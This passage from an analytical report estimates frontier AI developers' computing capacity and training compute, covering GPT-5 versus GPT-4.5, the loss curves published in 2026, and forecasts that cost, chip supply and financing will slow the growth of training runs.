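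Anthropic has not published its power capacity for these years, so Epoch AI used a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI, as a rival, may well have wanted to understate the figure, and Epoch AI widened its range to allow for errors. The memo's figure is about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's compute bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and the Amazon and Google chips it uses may have been cheaper.

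**Chip sales** are the starting point for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the parent company has bought, then allows for those not yet installed and those that other parts of the company use:

capacity = chips owned × share in operation × share allocated to the AI division

For Google DeepMind, this is 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The last factor, DeepMind's share of Google's operating compute, is the hardest to estimate. Google says that about half its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes both chips rented to outsiders and chips running DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half includes Gemini for consumers, DeepMind's research and unrelated systems such as ad selection. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's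 share was between 32% and 67%, so its highest estimate would be about twice its lowest even if it knew exactly how many chips Google had in operation.

Meta poses a similar problem because its AI chips also run the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, which are central to a business with more than $200 billion a year in advertising revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the AI division uses 33% to 81% of Meta's operating chips, and calls its own reasoning "vibe-sy". In late 2025, Meta also agreed to rent computing from several cloud companies. Most of it probably wasn't running by the end of the year, so Epoch AI added only about 90,000 H100-equivalents for these contracts.

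SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two data centres whose size the company had described in detail.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
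| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.3 |

The ranges overlap too much to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave it a slightly lower estimate of 615,000.

The comparison also depends on how Epoch AI counts models sold through other companies' clouds. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic pays for the computing and counts the full price as revenue. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI took 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI follows each company's own practice, so it includes this computing for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. It thinks this choice could change the estimates by around 10% to 25%.

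### When a bigger budget means bigger training runs

A developer can move its chips between training and serving users, so a larger compute budget doesn't necessarily mean larger training runs. OpenAI spent $9.5 billion more on compute in 2025 than in 2024. About $6.5 billion of the increase went to inference and only $3 billion to R&D, which consists mostly of experiments. The growth in OpenAI's total compute spending therefore mainly reflected demand for ChatGPT and its other products, which makes it a poor basis for predicting the growth of its final training runs.

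Capacity figures have the same limitation. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025. If a single run could have used them all, they would have supplied the 246 million H100-hours of Grok 4's training in less than 12 days. OpenAI could therefore have trained something much larger, but it could equally have used the same chips for thousands of small experiments.

Research is also getting harder to separate from inference. Reinforcement learning already involves a lot of inference, and researchers now use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Agents do the same kind of computing for researchers as for customers, so a company could reasonably count researchers' use of them as either research or inference.

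Developers could resolve some of this by publishing how they divide their compute. Anthropic has started to do so in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, whose three measures include compute allocation. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company.

Each model's own training compute is still the right measure for comparing two models. It relates most directly to scaling laws, and the EU's threshold uses it. A company's total budget would count the same compute for experiments and serving customers towards every model it released. The budget is more useful for judging what it would take to compete with a frontier developer. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in six months. If final training runs made up 10% to 23% of that, as Denain and Wu found for the companies they studied, those runs cost $18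 million to $42 million. A competitor that raised only that much could not also have paid for the research behind them.

How much outside money a developer needs also depends on its revenue. Z.ai's compute cost seven times its revenue in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's cost one and a half times its revenue in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and a compute bill of nearly $10 billion, so its revenue more than covered all its computing, including research. A new competitor would need investors to fund most of a compute bill that size.

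## Whether growth has slowed since GPT-4

Compute budgets have grown every year since GPT-4, but most of the increase has gone to experiments and to serving users. Between 2023 and 2025, the largest training runs grew about 4x a year, while the final runs behind the best models grew slowly. The two rates differed because the best models were often not the largest. Since Grok 4 in July 2025, developers have disclosed so little that outsiders can't tell how large the record run is.

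### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Before GPT-5, each main GPT model had used more training compute than the one before it, and each whole-number version had used about 100 times as much as the last. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI hasn't published a training compute figure for either model.

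GPT-4.5's training compute can be roughly estimated from Epoch AI's ranges for its cluster size and run length, which were also used to estimate its cost. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 40,000 H100s running for 90 days would do 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 running for 165 days would do 5.6 × 10^26. The geometric means of the two ranges give 2.6 × 10^26, about 13 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, so compute grew about 3.7x a year between them. That is fairly close to the old trend, and it was GPT-5 that departed from it. At 5x a year from GPT-4, a model released in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, would have taken about 10^27 FLOP.

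Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A threefold increase over that period is growth of about 1.55x a year, roughly the rate at which chip performance per dollar improved. A developer could therefore have increased compute at that rate without spending more on each training run.

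### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's size to how little compute developers had been using for post-training. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million.

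The new methods also let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $2 million of post-training needs $20 million of pretraining to match what used to take $200 million, with the same spending on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and differs between benchmarks.

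This explains why a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and training tasks that take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

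Chips were also in short supply. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months to complete such a run. Finishing in three months would have required more than 300,000, and OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve users and run experiments.

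The hardware used to serve models may also have limited their size. A very large model runs efficiently only on systems whose chips share a lot of memory, such as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 chips in one rack. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argued that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of these racks, probably in mid to late 2026. Epoch AI also lists cheaper inference as a possible motive, but gives it less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

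Another explanation is that extra pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and You believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, disagreed that pretraining was finished. He thought developers would return to it after using up the easy gains from reasoning methods, according to Transformer. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from GPT-5 alone, since a developer would shift money to post-training in either case.

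Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training would then take as much extra compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected the gains available for little extra compute to run out within about a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would take much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of text or of tasks for reinforcement learning.

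### The largest models and the best models

The trends in earlier sections are for the largest models, regardless of quality. Projecting growth of 4x and 5x a year from GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, shows how the record kept up with those rates. The GPT-4.5 range is the one calculated above.

| Date | Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
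| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | – | – |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | No estimate | – | 3.6 × 10^27 | 8.4 × 10^27 |

Grok 4's training compute is in line with growth of 4x per year since GPT-4 and well below what 5x per year would have produced. This suggests that the largest runs grew at the lower end of Epoch AI's usual range through mid-2025, which is at most a mild slowdown.

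Growth was uneven, though. At 4x to 5x a year, the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP should have appeared between March and May 2024. The first one in Epoch AI's data is Grok 3, from February 2025, nine to eleven months late. The record for training compute then caught up with the 4x-a-year trend within five months, so the slowdown that was clear at the end of 2024 had almost disappeared by July 2025.

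The estimated growth rate since GPT-4 also depends heavily on how much compute xAI's largest run used, which is uncertain. Transformer reports that some people put the run at 10^27 FLOP, a claim it calls dubious, while others put it closer to 10^26. Growth would be 5.4x a year using the higher figure and 2.0x using the lower one.

Grok 4 was not clearly better than its smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn, whose study of the 2018 bend is discussed above, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force" its way to a result. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the better training methods other companies had found. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth also used more than three times GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI says it did not clearly outperform the best competing models on benchmarks.

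Meanwhile, the best models improved faster than before. Epoch AI reports that frontier scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. For most of the first year of that period, the leading models' training compute was still within a factor of three of GPT-4's. Fast progress in capabilities is therefore poor evidence that training compute is still growing fast.

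### Estimates for the models of 2026

If the record had kept growing at 4x to 5x a year, it would now be between 3.6 × 10^27 and 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 7 to 17 times Grok 4's compute. If Grok 4 were still the largest run, and not just the largest known to Epoch AI, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 2.4x a year.

The most useful disclosure comes from Anthropic. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement in Kaplan's December post that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that this figure includes post-training. Although the statement doesn't name models, an upper limit from the developer is much better evidence than an outsider's guess from benchmark scores.

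If a leading model in December 2026 was trained with 10^26 FLOP, five times GPT-4's compute, then training compute had grown about 1.5x a year since March 2023. Epoch AI's factor of three implied the same slow rate for the best models up to 2025. Anthropic could have trained a far larger model. At 40% of peak 16-bit throughput, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

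The limit covers only "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, according to the wording Vladimir Nesov quotes in a reply to backslashN. He points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded it. He thinks Opus 5.5 could have too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably stayed below it. He infers this from the wording and has no compute figures for the models.

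Two of Epoch AI's numbers look high given Anthropic's statement. One is its speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Most later Claude models used 10^26 FLOP or less, so the true figure may well be in the lower part of Epoch AI's range, which starts at 5 × 10^25. The other is its projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Anthropic releases models often, and most of its 2026 models will not count towards the 30.

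OpenAI has published the loss of its base models but no FLOP totals, and there are no public compute estimates for Google's 2026 models or xAI's Grok 5. Nesov wrote that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion total parameters, but that isn't enough to estimate its compute. Pretraining would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP with one parameter in 30 active and 20 trillion training tokens. It would take 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 19 times as much, with one in eight active and 100 trillion tokens.

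A 100-day run in 8-bit precision at 40% utilisation would need about 530,000 H100-equivalents to reach the 4x line (3.6 × 10^27 FLOP) and 1.2 million to reach the 5x line (8.4 × 10^27 FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A run on the 4x line would have taken about 30% of that capacity, which is a large share for one model but possible. A run on the 5x line would have taken about 70%. Neither percentage counts the chips OpenAI added during 2026.

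Transformer reports that You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Growth of 4x a year would reach 10^27 around January 2026, and 5x a year around August 2025, so his forecast implied a slowdown that would delay such a run by a year or more. By the calculation above, 10^27 FLOP needs only about 150,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, so the largest developers could have trained a model at that scale sooner than he forecast, though no public estimate shows that any of them did.

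### What the published losses measure

Most of the leading models have no available FLOP totals, so the best new evidence about pretraining comes from two sets of loss measurements. OpenAI published one on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published the other on 4 December. Loss here means log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token in a text, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

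log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the *i*th token. A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or 0.69. If that probability were one quarter, the log-perplexity would be 1.39.

OpenAI tested 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, on internal code it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The average (geometric mean) probability the models gave the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

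The individual models fit Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, the one much larger model of that period, has about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Similarly, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

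The losses also partly support Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6. GPT-6.2's base model has a much lower loss than GPT-5.2's and a lower loss than GPT-4.5's, so OpenAI clearly returned to improving pretraining, as Epoch AI expected. The losses don't show whether GPT-6 took more compute than GPT-4.5, because better methods could have lowered the loss without a larger run. It probably did take more, given how many chips OpenAI has added since early 2025, but no published number confirms this.

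There are some reasons to distrust the size of the acceleration:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by 11% even if the model predicts the code equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this. An uncorrected change would hide some of the early progress and make the later fall look steeper by comparison.
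- The held-out dataset is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.
- A ratio with a very small number in the denominator is unstable. If the early rate had been 0.030 a year instead of 0.022, the acceleration would have been fivefold.

Anthropic's loss curve alone can't settle whether growth has slowed since GPT-4. Kaplan's chart also shows loss falling over time, but Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own text and units. Kaplan stresses that the measure also excludes reinforcement learning, which is where much of the extra compute since 2024 has gone.

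### Why loss can't be converted into FLOP

Scaling laws relate loss to compute, so it might seem possible to read a model's training compute off its loss. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute, *E* the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and *α* constants fitted to experiments. Solving for compute gives

*C* = (*A* / (*L* − *E*))^(1/*α*)

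The constants hold only for one training recipe (the model design, the training data and the methods) and one test text. A better recipe lowers the loss at the same compute, so the formula overestimates the FLOP used. The error can be large because *α* is small. If *α* is 0.15, for example, a method that lowers *A* by 10% doubles the compute estimate.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, a startup that builds coding models, matched the loss of DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model on private code with about 1/48 of the compute. Estimating the compute of Magic's model from its loss and DeepSeek's scaling law would therefore give an answer almost 50 times too high. The ratio varies with the test text, from 21x on mathematics papers to 127x on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic was evaluating its own model, but it measured loss per byte, which avoids the problem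 of comparing models with different tokenizers, and had another company check the results for the open models.

### How much of the fall compute can explain

OpenAI has not said how much of the drop in loss since February came from larger runs. Magic's results allow a rough guess, because the company trained models with the same recipe at four levels of compute, each about ten times the last. Loss on private code was 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, so each tenfold increase lowered it by 0.008 to 0.024. Assuming about four bytes per token, that is a drop in log-perplexity of 0.022 to 0.067.

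At METR's fitted rate, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months from February to November 2026. The table shows how much of that fall different increases would explain at Magic's rates of return. Better methods count as extra compute, on the assumption in Epoch AI's run-length calculation that they triple the value of compute each year.

| Assumption | Total increase | Share of the fall explained |
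|---|---|---|
| Nine months of compute growth at 5x a year | 3.3x | 10–30% |
| The same, plus nine months of better methods | 7.6x | 17–50% |
| A one-time 50-fold jump in compute | 50x | 32–97% |
| The same jump, plus two years of better methods | 450x | 50–150% |

The 50-fold jump is roughly what OpenAI would get by moving from a base model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4o (1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP) to one trained with 10^27 FLOP. All the percentages are crude, and the upper ends are probably too high, because Magic used different code and much smaller runs than OpenAI, and a tenfold increase usually yields less at a larger scale. Still, nine months of ordinary growth in compute and methods does not seem enough to explain the jump. Either OpenAI released gains it had accumulated earlier, or its methods have started to improve much faster.

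gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for stored-up gains. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, in gw's account, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the break in METR's fit. OpenAI would then have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of research in one go and used computing capacity that its earlier runs had left idle. The last row of the table shows that this could account for the whole fall, and gw reasonably treats it as the explanation that others have to beat.

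On that reading, OpenAI's compute stopped growing for a time and then caught up, and the loss should soon fall more slowly. The data don't show that slowdown yet. An unreleased model on OpenAI's chart, which METR left out of its fit, has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2.

Research on training methods suggests that better data is an important source of gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same benchmark performance by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together that is about a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9x a year. However, they used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and they expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to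 learn from text of mixed quality.

The gains from better methods and more compute are also hard to separate, because some methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might be worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times in a run of 10^25. A developer that adopts the design and scales up at the same time gets a gain that neither change would have produced alone. Patel and Han make the related point that much of the design work went into keeping training stable on larger clusters, so its main benefit was to make more compute usable.

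OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training FLOP, which would help explain why loss fell without revealing OpenAI's methods. Larger training runs would explain the fall if the 2026 models lay on the curve through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, while methods and data would explain most of it if the models lay well below that curve.

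## The argument that growth must slow

Developers publish too little for outsiders to tell whether the largest training runs are still growing as fast as they did until 2025. According to an older argument, that growth cannot last much longer in any case:

1. Training compute grows four to five times a year, while the computing a dollar buys grows about one and a half times.
2. Spending on the largest runs therefore has to multiply every year.
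3. Developers' revenue, investors' willingness to pay and ultimately the size of the economy limit that spending.
4. Once spending reaches its limit, training compute can grow only as fast as chips improve and the economy expands.

If chips improve 1.49x a year and the economy grows 3%, training compute can grow about 1.5x a year once spending can grow only as fast as the economy. Developers would then need almost four years to increase compute fivefold, which used to take them one year. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that the change will come between 2027 and 2029 and that growth will then be three to four times slower. At that rate, repeating the scale-up of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

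### When a fixed limit would bind

Over a long enough period the argument is hard to fault, because a cost that grows 3.4x a year eventually passes any fixed sum. The disagreement is about how soon. For a fixed limit,

years until the limit = ln(limit / current cost) / ln(growth factor of cost)

The table starts from Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million in July 2025. It shows cost growing at 3.4x a year, the rate implied by 5x growth in compute, and at 2.4x a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023.

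| Limit on the cost of one run | Reached at 3.4x a year | Reached at 2.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026) | spring 2029 | autumn 2030 |
| $330 billion (about 1% of US GDP) | late 2030 | end of 2032 |
| $1 trillion (roughly all AI capital spending in 2026) | autumn 2031 | early 2034 |

At the faster growth rate of 3.4x a year, raising the limit 20-fold delays reaching it by only about two and a half years. If computing became ten times cheaper overnight, the same growth would use up the saving in less than two years. A developer's whole compute budget would reach any of these limits sooner than the cost of a single run would.

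The first premise may be out of date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and if the compute used in the largest runs now grows only about 1.5x a year, better chips can provide all of that growth without higher spending.

Spending also doesn't have to rise as fast as compute for the next few years. Runs can still get somewhat longer, and developers can use more of their existing chips for a single run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it runs. The report projected that world capacity would grow 2.3x a year and training compute 4x to 5x. At those rates, and with no change in run length, a single run would use 10% of world capacity after about two years and all of it after five to seven.

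### Forecasts based on the 2018 trend

Researchers have been predicting the end of the trend since OpenAI first measured it. In 2018 OpenAI expected cost to limit growth eventually, but thought the 3.4-month doubling could continue for "several more years". The hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on all hardware. Companies were also using most of their neural-network computing for inference, so they could move chips to training. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a US House committee that he expected five more years of such growth from existing hardware technology.

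Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, called that a bold prediction and calculated when the money would run out. He assumed that compute doubled every 3.5 months, or grew tenfold in just under a year, and that computing became ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from AlphaGo Zero, which he thought had cost about $10 million including preparatory experiments, and considered two limits:

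- **$20 billion for a company**, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach it in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- **$200 billion for the US government**, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach it in five to six years.

Specialised chips that made computing another 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years, so Carey's full range was 3.5 to 10 years. In his notes, he confused years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year, which put the two limits three to six months too late. He presented the limits as upper bounds on how long the trend could last.

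Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), did a similar calculation with Google's cloud prices. On OpenAI's trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would cost over $450 million to train. A single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed US GDP by May 2027.

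Lohn and Musser expected chips to run out even earlier. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips a year were going into data centres, and probably fewer. By December 2025, according to their CSET report, a model on the trend line would need all the world's data-centre GPUs for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by only a year.

| Forecast | Assumed doubling time | Predicted limit | What happened |
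|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 3.4 months | No date, but "several more years" of growth | Growth slowed to about 4x a year around 2018 |
| Carey, 2018 | 3.5 months | $20 billion for one run in 2022–23, $200 billion in 2023–24 | Grok 4 cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 3.4 months | All data-centre chips by December 2025, US GDP by June 2026 | No known run came close to either |

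The trend they all extended had already broken or was about to break. Lyzhov pointed out the stall in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). If OpenAI's trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, a training run in July 2025 would have used about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, or 55,000 times Grok 4's compute.

Lohn and Musser noticed the break. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when the trend line called for 20,000, and they wrote that a slowdown might have begun. They still used the old line for their dates. Repeating the calculations with 4.2x annual growth, the rate Epoch AI later found for frontier models since 2018, gives much later ones:

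| Calculation | With the original doubling time | With compute growing 4.2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 | 2024 to 2027 |
| Carey, $200 billion | 2023 to 2024 | 2026 to early 2030 |
| Lohn and Musser, US GDP, from the trend line at the end of 2021 | June 2026 | late 2029 |
| Lohn and Musser, US GDP, from GPT-3's actual compute in 2020 | early 2027 | early 2032 |

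With the old doubling time, Lohn and Musser's calculation gives nearly the same date whether it starts from the trend line or from GPT-3. The slower growth rate moves the date by three to five years.

These forecasts were right that a 3.4-month doubling could not last, but cost did not end it. Growth slowed while the largest runs still cost a few million dollars, far below anyone's spending limit. The third obstacle in the CSET report, the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips, did not stop developers for long either. The report's example of a complicated run, Megatron-Turing NLG, used 4,480 GPUs in 2021, and GPT-4.5 probably used at least 40,000 faster ones about three years later.

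Later versions of the argument assume slower growth. The think tank CNAS (2024) also called the growth of training compute unsustainable, but estimated that compute for the largest models doubled about every seven months and its cost about every ten. At that rate, starting from a $50 million run in 2024, costs would not reach Carey's $200 billion limit until around 2034.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

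Chip supply is a tighter limit today than the size of the economy. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Dividing 2.5 by the 1.49x improvement in price-performance gives growth in chip spending of about 1.7x a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending at about the same rate, 70% a year.

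OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, because OpenAI took a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, other companies running open models, and systems such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

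Whether the five developers had less than half of the computing capacity in operation depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go into operation, about 16 million were running, and the five had 38% of them. If chips take six months, about 12 million were running, and the five had 51%.

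A group of developers that grows faster than supply will eventually need every chip:

years until the group needs all chips = ln(1 / current share) / ln(group's growth factor / supply's growth factor)

If a group holds half the world's compute, and its compute grows 4x a year while the world's supply grows 2.5x, it would hold the entire supply in ln 2 / ln 1.6 years, or about a year and a half. The next table also shows the result for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, and for supply growing 3x a year, as the world's installed capacity did in 2025. If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in installed capacity will gradually fall to that rate.

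| Group growing 4x a year | Share at the start | Supply grows 3x a year | Supply grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Five leading developers | 50% | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |

The shortest of these periods, counted from the end of 2025, ends in mid-2027. The five developers probably won't all grow that fast, and Epoch AI doesn't know the growth rates of Google's and Meta's AI divisions. But they would struggle to get more compute well before reaching 100%, because long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity. In addition, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and several of them need it for their own products.

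Dean (2025) had already made a similar projection in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year through 2027 and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x a year, so that company's compute would grow 3.4x a year. He projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million.

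Once the leading developers can't increase their share, growth of 4x a year requires total supply to grow 4x a year too. Spending on chips and data centres would then have to rise 4 / 1.49, or 2.7x, every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

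### Whether investors will pay

AI capital spending is already large relative to the economy. In 2026 it was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion, equal to almost 1% of world output or about 3% of US GDP. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's total for the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, some of which pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported capital spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up 11% from the previous quarter, and forecast that the annual figure would pass $1 trillion in 2027.

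Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle used to pay for most of their capital spending out of their profits. In June, Epoch AI calculated that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending.

Anthropic's recent borrowing indicates how far lenders will go. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

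About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover losses on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

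| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

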